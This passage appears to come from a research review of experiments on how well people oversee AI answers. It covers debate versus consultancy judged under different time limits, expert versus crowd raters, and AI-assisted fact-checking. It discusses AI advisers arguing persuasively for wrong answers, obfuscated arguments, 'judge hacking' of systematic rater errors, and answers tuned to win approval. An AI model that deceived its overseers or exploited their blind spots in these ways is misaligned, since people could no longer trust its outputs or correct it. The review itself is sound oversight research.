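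Other recent experiments vary the help people receive and provide little evidence about time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences for an hour, with or without an AI fact-checker, and were told to spend more time on fewer sentences. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed legal cases with or without an AI assistant, and both groups had ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, whereas Pang and colleagues counted blanks as wrong. If an audit used a rule like the website's, the fast condition would include approvals that no rater had given.

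*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the expert evaluator from Cotra's proposal but replaces the exam with a more realistic task, in which a person who lacks the skill to specify or check a piece of software guides a model as it writes the requirements. Such a document has no answer key, so the findings depend on the expert being a better judge than the model.

When no single expert is good enough, several might each contribute part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which state that a particular option is wrong without giving the right one. A heart specialist may not recognise a rare disease but may be sure that it isn't a heart condition. In the simplest case, each question has $K$ options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If the experts rule out the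 model's own answer in a share $q$ of the questions, its accuracy is

$$1 - (K-1)\,q.$$

With four options and a $q$ of 10%, the model is right 70% of the time. This calculation can give an overall score for a model that no expert could grade alone, but it leaves most individual answers unchecked. An auditor could use it to estimate how many approved answers are wrong, but not which ones.

It is unclear how much of this work AI companies use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight methods in production, and no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

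## Debates judged by hurried and unhurried people

Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Several experiments have tested this on people using the QuALITY reading questions. Debate didn't help judges who had 90 seconds, but it usually helped those who could take their time. The experiments also differed in many other ways, however, and one that gave judges five minutes found no benefit either.

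### Ninety seconds with two arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers argued for one of two possible answers to each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents for a wrong one, which gave them good reason to make wrong answers convincing.

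The 194 judges, all online workers, could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. They then saw the whole story alone, with the extracts, or with the extracts and the arguments. Different people judged the same questions in each condition, always with the same time limit.

With the story alone, judges chose the correct answer 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The extracts raised accuracy to between 72% and 74%. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was between 68% and 72%, so the arguments did not improve it.

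The arguments did influence judges. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges chose its answer about 1.2 percentage points more often, and for every extra extract, about 4 points more often. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length did not indicate which answer was right. Some judges noticed that the arguments could mislead. Of 91 who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped relying on them, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the rest.

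### One minute against two

Parrish and colleagues also directly tested time limits, in a pilot with 55 judges. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds per question. Some judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so in the second round they allowed 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round, half the questions had a 90-second limit and half had a 120-second limit.

Raising the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds made judges only very slightly more accurate. Parrish and colleagues report in the main text that judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90, but in the appendix they mention that accuracy increased with longer limits, mostly among judges who saw only the story. Both could be true if the other judges became less accurate. The researchers conclude that the limit made little difference.

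The pilot was fairly large but could not rule out a modest effect. The final collection has 1,472 questions. If the three rounds were about equal in size, a sixth of the questions, or roughly 245, had the longest limit. With five verdicts per question, the margin of error for comparing two sets of that size is nearly four percentage points either way, and more if verdicts on the same question tend to agree.

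Each time limit also applied to a different set of questions, and the longer limits came in later rounds. By then the judges had practised, and the writers had seen which of their arguments worked. Comparing 60 with 90 seconds within the second round, and 90 with 120 within the third, avoids this problem but leaves fewer questions to compare.

The choice of time limits matters more, because both were very short. Two arguments and their extracts could run to about 400 words, which takes most people well over a minute to read. At that length, judges with 60 seconds couldn't finish reading, and judges with 120 seconds had little time left to search a 5,000-word story. The pilot therefore compared two sets of hurried judgments. Doubling such a short limit may have little effect even if allowing ten minutes would have a large one.

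### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The arguments in the first study did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut them for a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave judges up to five minutes per verdict. In a pilot, the judges they later chose for the main study had typically spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and just under two minutes with the story, so few should have felt rushed.

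The 16 judges gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the rebuttals, with the story available both times. For comparison, they also judged questions twice with only the extracts. This condition is somewhat like a retest control, although judges saw some new extracts before the second verdict.

| | First verdict correct | Second verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts | 74.8% | 74.8% |
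| Story, extracts and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Neither the arguments nor the second look made a statistically significant difference to these net figures.

Judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that guessing no longer paid, the share of correct verdicts rose on the second look from 60.6% to 64.7% with arguments, and from 63.3% to 66.7% without them. The share of wrong verdicts stayed at about 13% or 14% throughout, so the second look apparently helped some undecided judges make up their minds.

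### Judges who could take their time

In the next experiments, judges never saw the story. They had to rely on what the debaters wrote and on short quotations that software had checked against the text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they wanted, at a small cost to their score:

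$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who gives both answers 50% at the start scores −1. The score affected a judge's place on a leaderboard but not their pay.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates. In consultancy, where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, they chose correctly in 74% of sessions. Advisers defending a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Consultancies lasted longer than debates (4.0 rounds on average against 2.7) and revealed more of the story (5.8% against 3.5%), but the extra conversation and quoted text did not make up for the lack of an opponent.

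The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges in consultancy would therefore have scored better by calling the question a toss-up and stopping there, even though they were right three times out of four. They made too many confident mistakes, which the scoring formula penalizes heavily.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 repeated quotations and lied unconvincingly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. It drafted each argument 16 times, and a model selected the draft most likely to persuade a judge. These debates had three rounds and at most 900 words.

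The 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy. Across the whole project, judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts. That averages at least nine minutes per verdict, enough time to read 900 words twice.

Both teams read the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts to find out what had gone wrong. A verdict could have more than one cause.

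| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | | |
| Honest debater missed good evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked something important | 38% | 25% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | not applicable |
| **Consultancy** | | |
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | 52% | 74% |

The judges who stopped after one round came closest to making snap judgments. A further 8% of wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who changed their minds and stopped at once, before anyone could challenge their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues sensibly suggest making judges wait for another round in both situations. But they examined only mistakes, and we can't tell how risky it is to stop early without knowing how many correct verdicts came equally early. The percentages for human debaters are also based on only about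 25 wrong verdicts in each condition.

For most of the consultancy errors, access to the story would help more than extra time.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues also tested how more persuasive arguments affect accuracy. With an AI model as judge, consultancy became less accurate when advisers were more persuasive, because selecting among drafts helped wrong advisers more than right ones. Debate became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the same selection helped the honest side more.

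The evidence from human judges is more limited but supports the same conclusion. People were less accurate when less persuasive models debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did. When those models acted as advisers, people's accuracy differed less between right and wrong advisers. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, although either change alone could be due to chance.

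An ordinary chatbot answer resembles consultancy because it argues for one conclusion and no opponent replies. If selecting such answers for approval makes the wrong ones more convincing, patient raters may still be misled, since the judges in these experiments were patient too.

### Time was only one of the differences

The table compares the four studies. Its accuracy figures for the two-turn study are for the second verdict, under the original bonuses.

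| | One turn | Two turns | Human debaters | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per verdict | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | No limit, small cost per round | At least 9 minutes on average |
| Could judges search the story? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exchange | One argument each | Argument and rebuttal | As long as the judge wanted | Three rounds |
| Could judges ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In some sessions |
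| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 debaters and researchers | 21 selected annotators |
| Correct without arguments | 72–74% | 75% | Not measured | 60% |
| Correct with debate | 68–72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |

The questions also differed. The two later teams used only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, which removed many of the ambiguous ones. Parrish and colleagues found that some of their questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these questions were defensible. The debaters included freelance writers, competitive debaters and a language model with 16 attempts at each argument. Payment and feedback also varied.

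Michael and colleagues think access to the story mattered. Judges who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the arguments and pay the debaters little attention. Judges without the story have only the arguments to rely on, so debate can help them more.

The two-turn study is the best evidence that time alone doesn't explain the difference, because its judges had five minutes and still gained nothing from the arguments. The GPT-4 debates support this, since unhurried judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. But judges may still need time to benefit from a good debate. To test this, researchers could randomly assign judges to read the same finished transcripts for either 90 seconds or ten minutes. The transcripts from Khan and colleagues would suit this well, because judges in that study were just as accurate when they only read a debate as when they took part.

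In one of their preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300. Judges who only read the debates were between 86% and 92% accurate in every experiment, so tripling the length of the arguments can't have made a large difference.

### Verdicts before and after the arguments

Unlike judges who knew nothing about a story, people who rate answers about health or politics often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, took part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, then judged the claims again. Each task took about 11 minutes on average, and there were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

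Because the same people judged the same claims twice, the published percentages allow us to work out how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Correct after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 9.6% | 19.0% |

Accuracy barely changed after consultancy, although 37% of verdicts did. Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of verdicts, but debate did better because fewer people abandoned a correct verdict. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct verdict in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

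After judges heard the adviser's position, their agreement with it rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and from 39% to 63% when the adviser was wrong. They became barely better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity, $d'$, rose from about 0.58 to 0.67) but much more willing to accept whatever the adviser argued (the response criterion fell from about zero to −0.66).

The study had no retest control, and 14% of verdicts changed even when the adviser had argued for the judge's own first answer. But when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 51% of the judges who had started out right switched to it, which is hard to explain by chance.

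Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people who each judged one session. The questions covered little-known topics in science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

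Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a drop well within chance. Judges in the debate group were wrong more often at first and so had more to correct, which makes the comparison less clearly favourable to debate. The 507 people were spread over five experiments, with about 100 in each group, so the final gap of about 9 points could easily be luck.

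In another group, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues describe this as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is too uncertain to show that.

Even after a debate, these judges did little better than guessing between two answers, while the judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues chose correctly 88% of the time. Verified quotations may explain part of the difference. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. In their tests with an AI judge, removing the quotations lowered accuracy, and showing the quotations without arguments raised it. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people, who did best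 with extracts alone.

### Arguments too long to check

In all these debates, a few quotations could settle the question. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder case in 2020, when they ran debates between people on physics questions with counter-intuitive answers. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater could make what Barnes called an obfuscated argument, a long argument built from many small steps, at least one of them wrong. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong.

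A debate judge normally doesn't have to check every step of an argument, because the opponent points to the weakest one and the judge examines only that. When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater can't point to the flawed step and can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, so the objection doesn't help the judge decide.

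Suppose an argument has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and a judge needs three minutes to check each step. In 15 minutes the judge can check five steps, which gives a one-in-eight chance of reaching the bad one. Checking all 40 would take two hours. Even a judge who reaches the bad step may miss the mistake, as someone who understands the subject better already has. An audit that compared verdicts made after one minute with verdicts made after 15 would therefore find few reversals, even though the approved answers were wrong.

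Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their own debates. They point out that their setting differed in several ways, including the use of quotations and questions from the judge. The debates were also about short stories, which rarely require 40 steps of reasoning. They ask judges for probabilities partly so that a confused judge can answer 50% instead of picking a side. That helps only if judges know when they are confused, and in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

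### Mistakes that judges share

The original case for debate assumes that judges are reasonably good at recognising the better argument. Their occasional slips matter less than systematic errors, because slips would favour either side about equally. A systematic error, such as a common misconception or a preference for long arguments, favours the same side every time, and a debater can learn to exploit it during training. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others showed in a 2026 theoretical paper that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. They call the practice judge hacking.

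Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and the UK AI Security Institute both suggested in 2025 that using several judges might help. This depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each judge with a 40% chance of being right on a question, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the shared mistake more likely. Voudouris and others therefore recommend juries whose members are likely to make different mistakes.

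Accuracy rose in both human tests of combined verdicts. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't tell whether the gain came from cancelling out the judges' mistakes or from averaging over better and worse debates. Carro and colleagues found that, with weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. Judges working alone gained 16 points, compared with 19.5 for weighted voting, so most of the improvement probably came from the debate.

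The choice of judges can work against this remedy. Khan and colleagues selected their 21 judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. Selecting for agreement is a common way to remove careless raters without an answer key, but it can also remove people who would have disagreed when the others were wrong.

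## The same answers before novices, experts and people with references

Many judges in the debate experiments had plenty of time and still chose wrongly because they couldn't see the story. An audit that varies only time will miss errors that the same raters would catch with the right source, or that only a specialist would notice.

Disagreements between raters with different training are also hard to interpret. When an expert rejects an answer that a novice approved, the novice may have missed an error, or the two may see the same things in the answer but disagree about what makes an answer good.

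### Half an hour on the web without training

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that people couldn't find the answers by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results of Rein and others, who reported that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. People with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

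Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, as the calculation for Bowman's exam questions also assumes, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

No group answered in a hurry, so the scores don't directly show how much the half hour helped. But it can't have added more than nine points unless the wrong options were so tempting that hurried people would have scored worse than guessing. Extra time helped far more on the QuALITY reading questions, where most people could find the answer by reading the passage.

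GPQA is an extreme case because its writers designed the questions to be hard to answer with web searches. A rater who has to check a date or a quotation will benefit far more from half an hour online. More time helps little when the error is in specialist reasoning that the rater can't follow even with the right page open.

These people were answering questions, not judging AI outputs, and the percentages are averages for two separate groups. GPQA did compare the groups question by question to select GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. As with the hard half of QuALITY, choosing questions this way exaggerates the gap, and new experts and non-experts would probably score closer together.

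Suppose a model answers 96% of the 198 Diamond questions correctly and gets about 8 wrong. A non-expert then answers each question independently and rejects the model's answer whenever it differs from their own. If the non-expert is right 34% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, they would reject about 125 right answers and 6 wrong ones. An expert who is right 74% of the time would reject about 49 right answers and 7 wrong ones.

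The calculation is pessimistic, because a rater who can read the model's reasoning may spot a mistake without solving the whole problem. But it shows why we can't automatically use an expert's rejection as the reference label when a model is this accurate. Experts also change their minds about work in their own field after studying it longer, as a later section describes.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

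Machine translation researchers have had people with different training rate the same translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used 1,418 short English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from a 2020 news translation competition. Each segment had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

Crowd workers and professional translators scored these versions on the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and could read the rest of the document. The table averages the published scores, leaving out one unusual human translation into German, discussed below.

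| | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Human translations | 5.26 | 5.03 | −0.23 |
| Machine translations | 5.00 | 3.68 | −1.32 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Human translations | 5.06 | 4.32 | −0.74 |
| Machine translations | 5.01 | 3.98 | −1.03 |

The professionals gave lower scores than the crowd workers throughout. In German, the drop was over a point larger for machine translations than for human ones. Stricter standards alone should have lowered both by about the same amount, so this suggests that the crowd workers had missed errors in the machine translations. In English, the difference was much smaller, at about 0.3 points.

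The two groups also ranked the systems differently. For Chinese, the crowd workers' favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The professionals ranked one human translation second, but the crowd ranked it seventh. The crowd's average scores for all ten versions were within 0.28 points of each other, so very small differences decided the order. The crowd's ranking was also noisier because each segment had only one crowd rating, compared with three from professionals.

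Freitag and colleagues compared verdicts on single segments as well as averages. As their standard they used a separate group of professionals who marked every error in the text and labelled it as major, minor or neutral. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of items. If two groups put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

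The professionals who gave scores and those who marked errors mostly agreed on which systems were better. On single segments, though, tau was only about 0.5, so they ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. The groups had different instructions, so this isn't a true retest control, but it shows how much experts can disagree about one segment. When a crowd worker and a professional disagree about a segment, expertise may not be the reason.

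*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older translation systems, and that their findings may not hold for better ones. A bilingual amateur can easily tell garbled text from readable text, but once every system writes fluently, the remaining differences lie in errors that are harder to see. Chatbot answers have improved in the same way, so evidence that untrained raters were good enough for an earlier model may be out of date.

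### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, varied what people could consult. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether 20 claims each were true or false, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them misleading. Half were false.

Five groups of 16 people were each shown different information. The first group saw only the claim. The second saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, but couldn't try a new query as they could with a real search engine. The third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false, based on the same paragraphs, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was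 false.

People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Those who read the explanation needed about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those who read the paragraphs. The comparison between the two changes when we separate out the 22% of claims on which ChatGPT reached the wrong conclusion.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
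|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice anything that needed a closer look. Many said the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved text, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

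People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. When people also had the paragraphs, they mostly caught the errors by reading those.

People who had both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, the people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the paragraphs. That difference could be chance, since each group gave about 70 verdicts on such claims. Still, there is no sign that adding the explanation helped people check the claims, and it may have given them a conclusion to look for.

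Showing both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also made the right ones less useful, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false statement. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated this as fact in the supporting explanation and correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing one. Readers without the reference paragraphs had no good way to tell which was right.

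The average results depend heavily on how often the AI is right. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation gained 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, an assistant that was right a share $a$ of the time would produce better average accuracy whenever

$$8a > 19(1-a),$$

which means whenever $a$ is above about 70%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would score almost 7 points higher with explanations than with paragraphs, yet they would still accept about two-thirds of its errors. A company that chose its raters' tools by average accuracy would therefore prefer explanations, even if it employed the raters to catch the remaining errors.

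The groups contained different people, so comparing them can't provide a flip rate. The participants also weren't rating AI outputs in the usual sense, although deciding whether to believe ChatGPT's explanation is similar.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers were accurate. The reference labels were the majority votes of three trained fact-checkers. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Without its help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences.

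The researchers then combined the AI fact-checker's verdicts with the raters'. They ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences (about 15% of the total), they used the raters' majority verdict instead. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences and the raters on 71.3%, so the switch added about $0.15 \times 10.8 = 1.6$ points to overall accuracy, bringing it to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

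Next they divided raters into ten groups and showed nine of them different parts of the fact-checker's work, while the tenth saw none. Only the search results and selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. They raised it from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, and didn't lower it when that verdict was wrong.

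Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, scoring 86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences it had misjudged, and a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this. Raters who saw opposing arguments, as in a debate, did about as well as those with no help. The researchers suspect many of them ignored the long text.

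With help from the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the new experiment was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% using their verdicts. This suggests the quotations may have added about one point, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the rounds had different numbers of ratings per sentence. In that later round, the quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

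Each condition used different raters on the same sentences, and the published results are averages, reported separately for sentences where the AI was right and where it was wrong. An auditor who repeats such an experiment should test assisted and unassisted raters at the same stage of practice. Otherwise, the effect of practice can be mistaken for the effect of the tool, or can hide it.

### Corrections that assisted raters stopped making

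*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a wider range of tasks. Its 3,957 items included factual questions, judgments about bias, signs of deception and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. At least three people judged each item without help, and others judged it with one of two kinds of AI help.

One kind offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. The researchers showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping raters would compare them critically. The other divided the task into steps and filled in those the model was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the majority verdict of three raters.

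| | No help | Candidate answers | Task in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the matching model got wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The overall figures hardly moved because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model that produced the candidate answers, a version of Sonnet, was wrong on about 1,370 items when it answered alone. Unassisted raters got roughly 500 of these right, and raters who saw the candidates got about 280, some 220 fewer. But raters who saw the candidates gave about 190 more correct verdicts on items where the model was right. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one in a test of deception, and 16% in a test of emotional intelligence.

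Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and don't establish what the help caused. They also sorted the items by the model's separate answer, which wasn't always the advice that raters saw. But every condition used the same items, so the comparison shows where accuracy changed as well as how much. Assisted raters did worse on the items that the model got wrong, which are the items where a rater's work is most valuable.

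Unassisted raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans. This fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the steps. Assisted raters also judged the safe plans more accurately, so some of the change may reflect greater leniency rather than worse judgment. Spending much longer on each item often didn't improve accuracy.

An assistant that criticises an answer may push raters in the other direction. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had raters with relevant education judge short AI answers about climate change. Some saw critiques by GPT-4, which quoted Wikipedia on questions of substance. To test whether the critiques pointed raters to real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples that each contained a known fault. At least two of three raters noticed 77% of the faults when they had the critiques and 60%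 when they didn't.

That is a difference of five examples. Because all 30 contained a fault, the test can't show whether the critiques made raters more discerning or just more likely to report problems. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that a critique could convince raters of a problem that doesn't exist. They also found that when people rated ordinary GPT-4 answers without critiques, those who had used critiques in earlier studies reported more problems than those who had never seen one. If raters in an audit judge first with the tool and then without it, the tool may affect both verdicts.

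### When experts and novices want different things

A German translation in Freitag and colleagues' study shows how raters can disagree without anyone missing an error. Linguists had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could, changing its vocabulary and sentence structure. Crowd workers scored it below two of the machine systems, and the competition's own raters ranked it last or nearly last. The professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

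A rater who marks down a free translation for departing from the original is correct that it departs, and closeness might be the right standard for a legal contract. But a rater might also compare words because they can't judge the meaning with confidence, so a standard can come from a lack of skill. A system that learned to translate word for word could get high ratings from such raters even where a freer translation would be better.

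Scoring marked errors makes the role of standards explicit. Freitag and colleagues deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. A translation with one serious mistranslation loses 5 points and ranks below a translation with four awkward phrases, which loses 4. If the deduction for a major error were 3 points, the order would be reversed, even though everyone had found the same five errors. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the translation systems. A rater who gives a single overall score also weights errors, but without stating the weights.

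In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of training looked for factual errors in 70 answers about medication from doctors and 70 from a chatbot.

| Evaluator | Doctors' answers with errors | Chatbot's answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The expert found errors in about 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, but also in about 11 points more of the doctors' answers, so there is no sign that the chatbot's errors were especially hard for the beginner to spot. The expert may have known more, or counted smaller inaccuracies as errors. The advanced evaluator reported fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, which doesn't fit a simple effect of training. The study appears to have had only one evaluator at each level, in which case personal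 habits could explain the differences as much as expertise.

This study also measured agreement item by item, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.49 for whether an answer contained errors and 0.94 for which answer was better, because all three evaluators preferred the doctor's answer at least 97% of the time. An audit that recorded only preferences would have missed the many flips between beginner and expert on whether an answer contained errors. The expert and the advanced evaluator must have disagreed about errors in at least 16 of the 70 chatbot answers, since one found errors in 39 and the other in 23.

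Patients and doctors may judge medical answers by different criteria. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while doctors in one of the reviewed studies rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. A patient who finds an answer clear and a doctor who finds it unsafe can both be right. The patient has been misled only if they also assumed the answer was safe.

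Emotional support is harder to judge because no fact determines whether a reply is good. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication. Agreement between the two groups was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that the crowd workers lacked training in the theories behind the ratings and paid more attention to the writer's apparent intentions than to what the message expressed. Crowd workers who gave credit for good intentions did not necessarily miss anything in the message.

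Lay raters may also disagree with experts partly because they disagree with one another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that agreement on three qualities of AI emotional support was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between experts, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 between lay raters. The two sets of figures use different statistics and samples, but the gap is wide. An auditor should therefore check how much lay raters agree with one another before attributing their disagreement with experts to a lack of training.

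Experts who agree may still be wrong, since they may share a theory that users have no reason to accept. Disagreement among experts also isn't always an error to remove. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as part of what researchers should study, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase real differences between raters. If the reference labels come from experts, an auditor should keep each expert's verdict and reasons as well as the majority result.

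The auditor can also use those reasons to test why a novice and an expert disagreed, by showing the novice the expert's specific objection, such as a wrong dose or a mistranslated clause, with the evidence for it. If the novice admits missing the problem and withdraws the approval, the first verdict came from a lack of knowledge. If the novice accepts that the objection is true but still approves, the novice and the expert have different standards. Some novices will give way just because the objection comes from an expert, so the auditor should mix in a few false objections and count how often novices accept them.

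## Answers trained to win approval from raters with three to ten minutes

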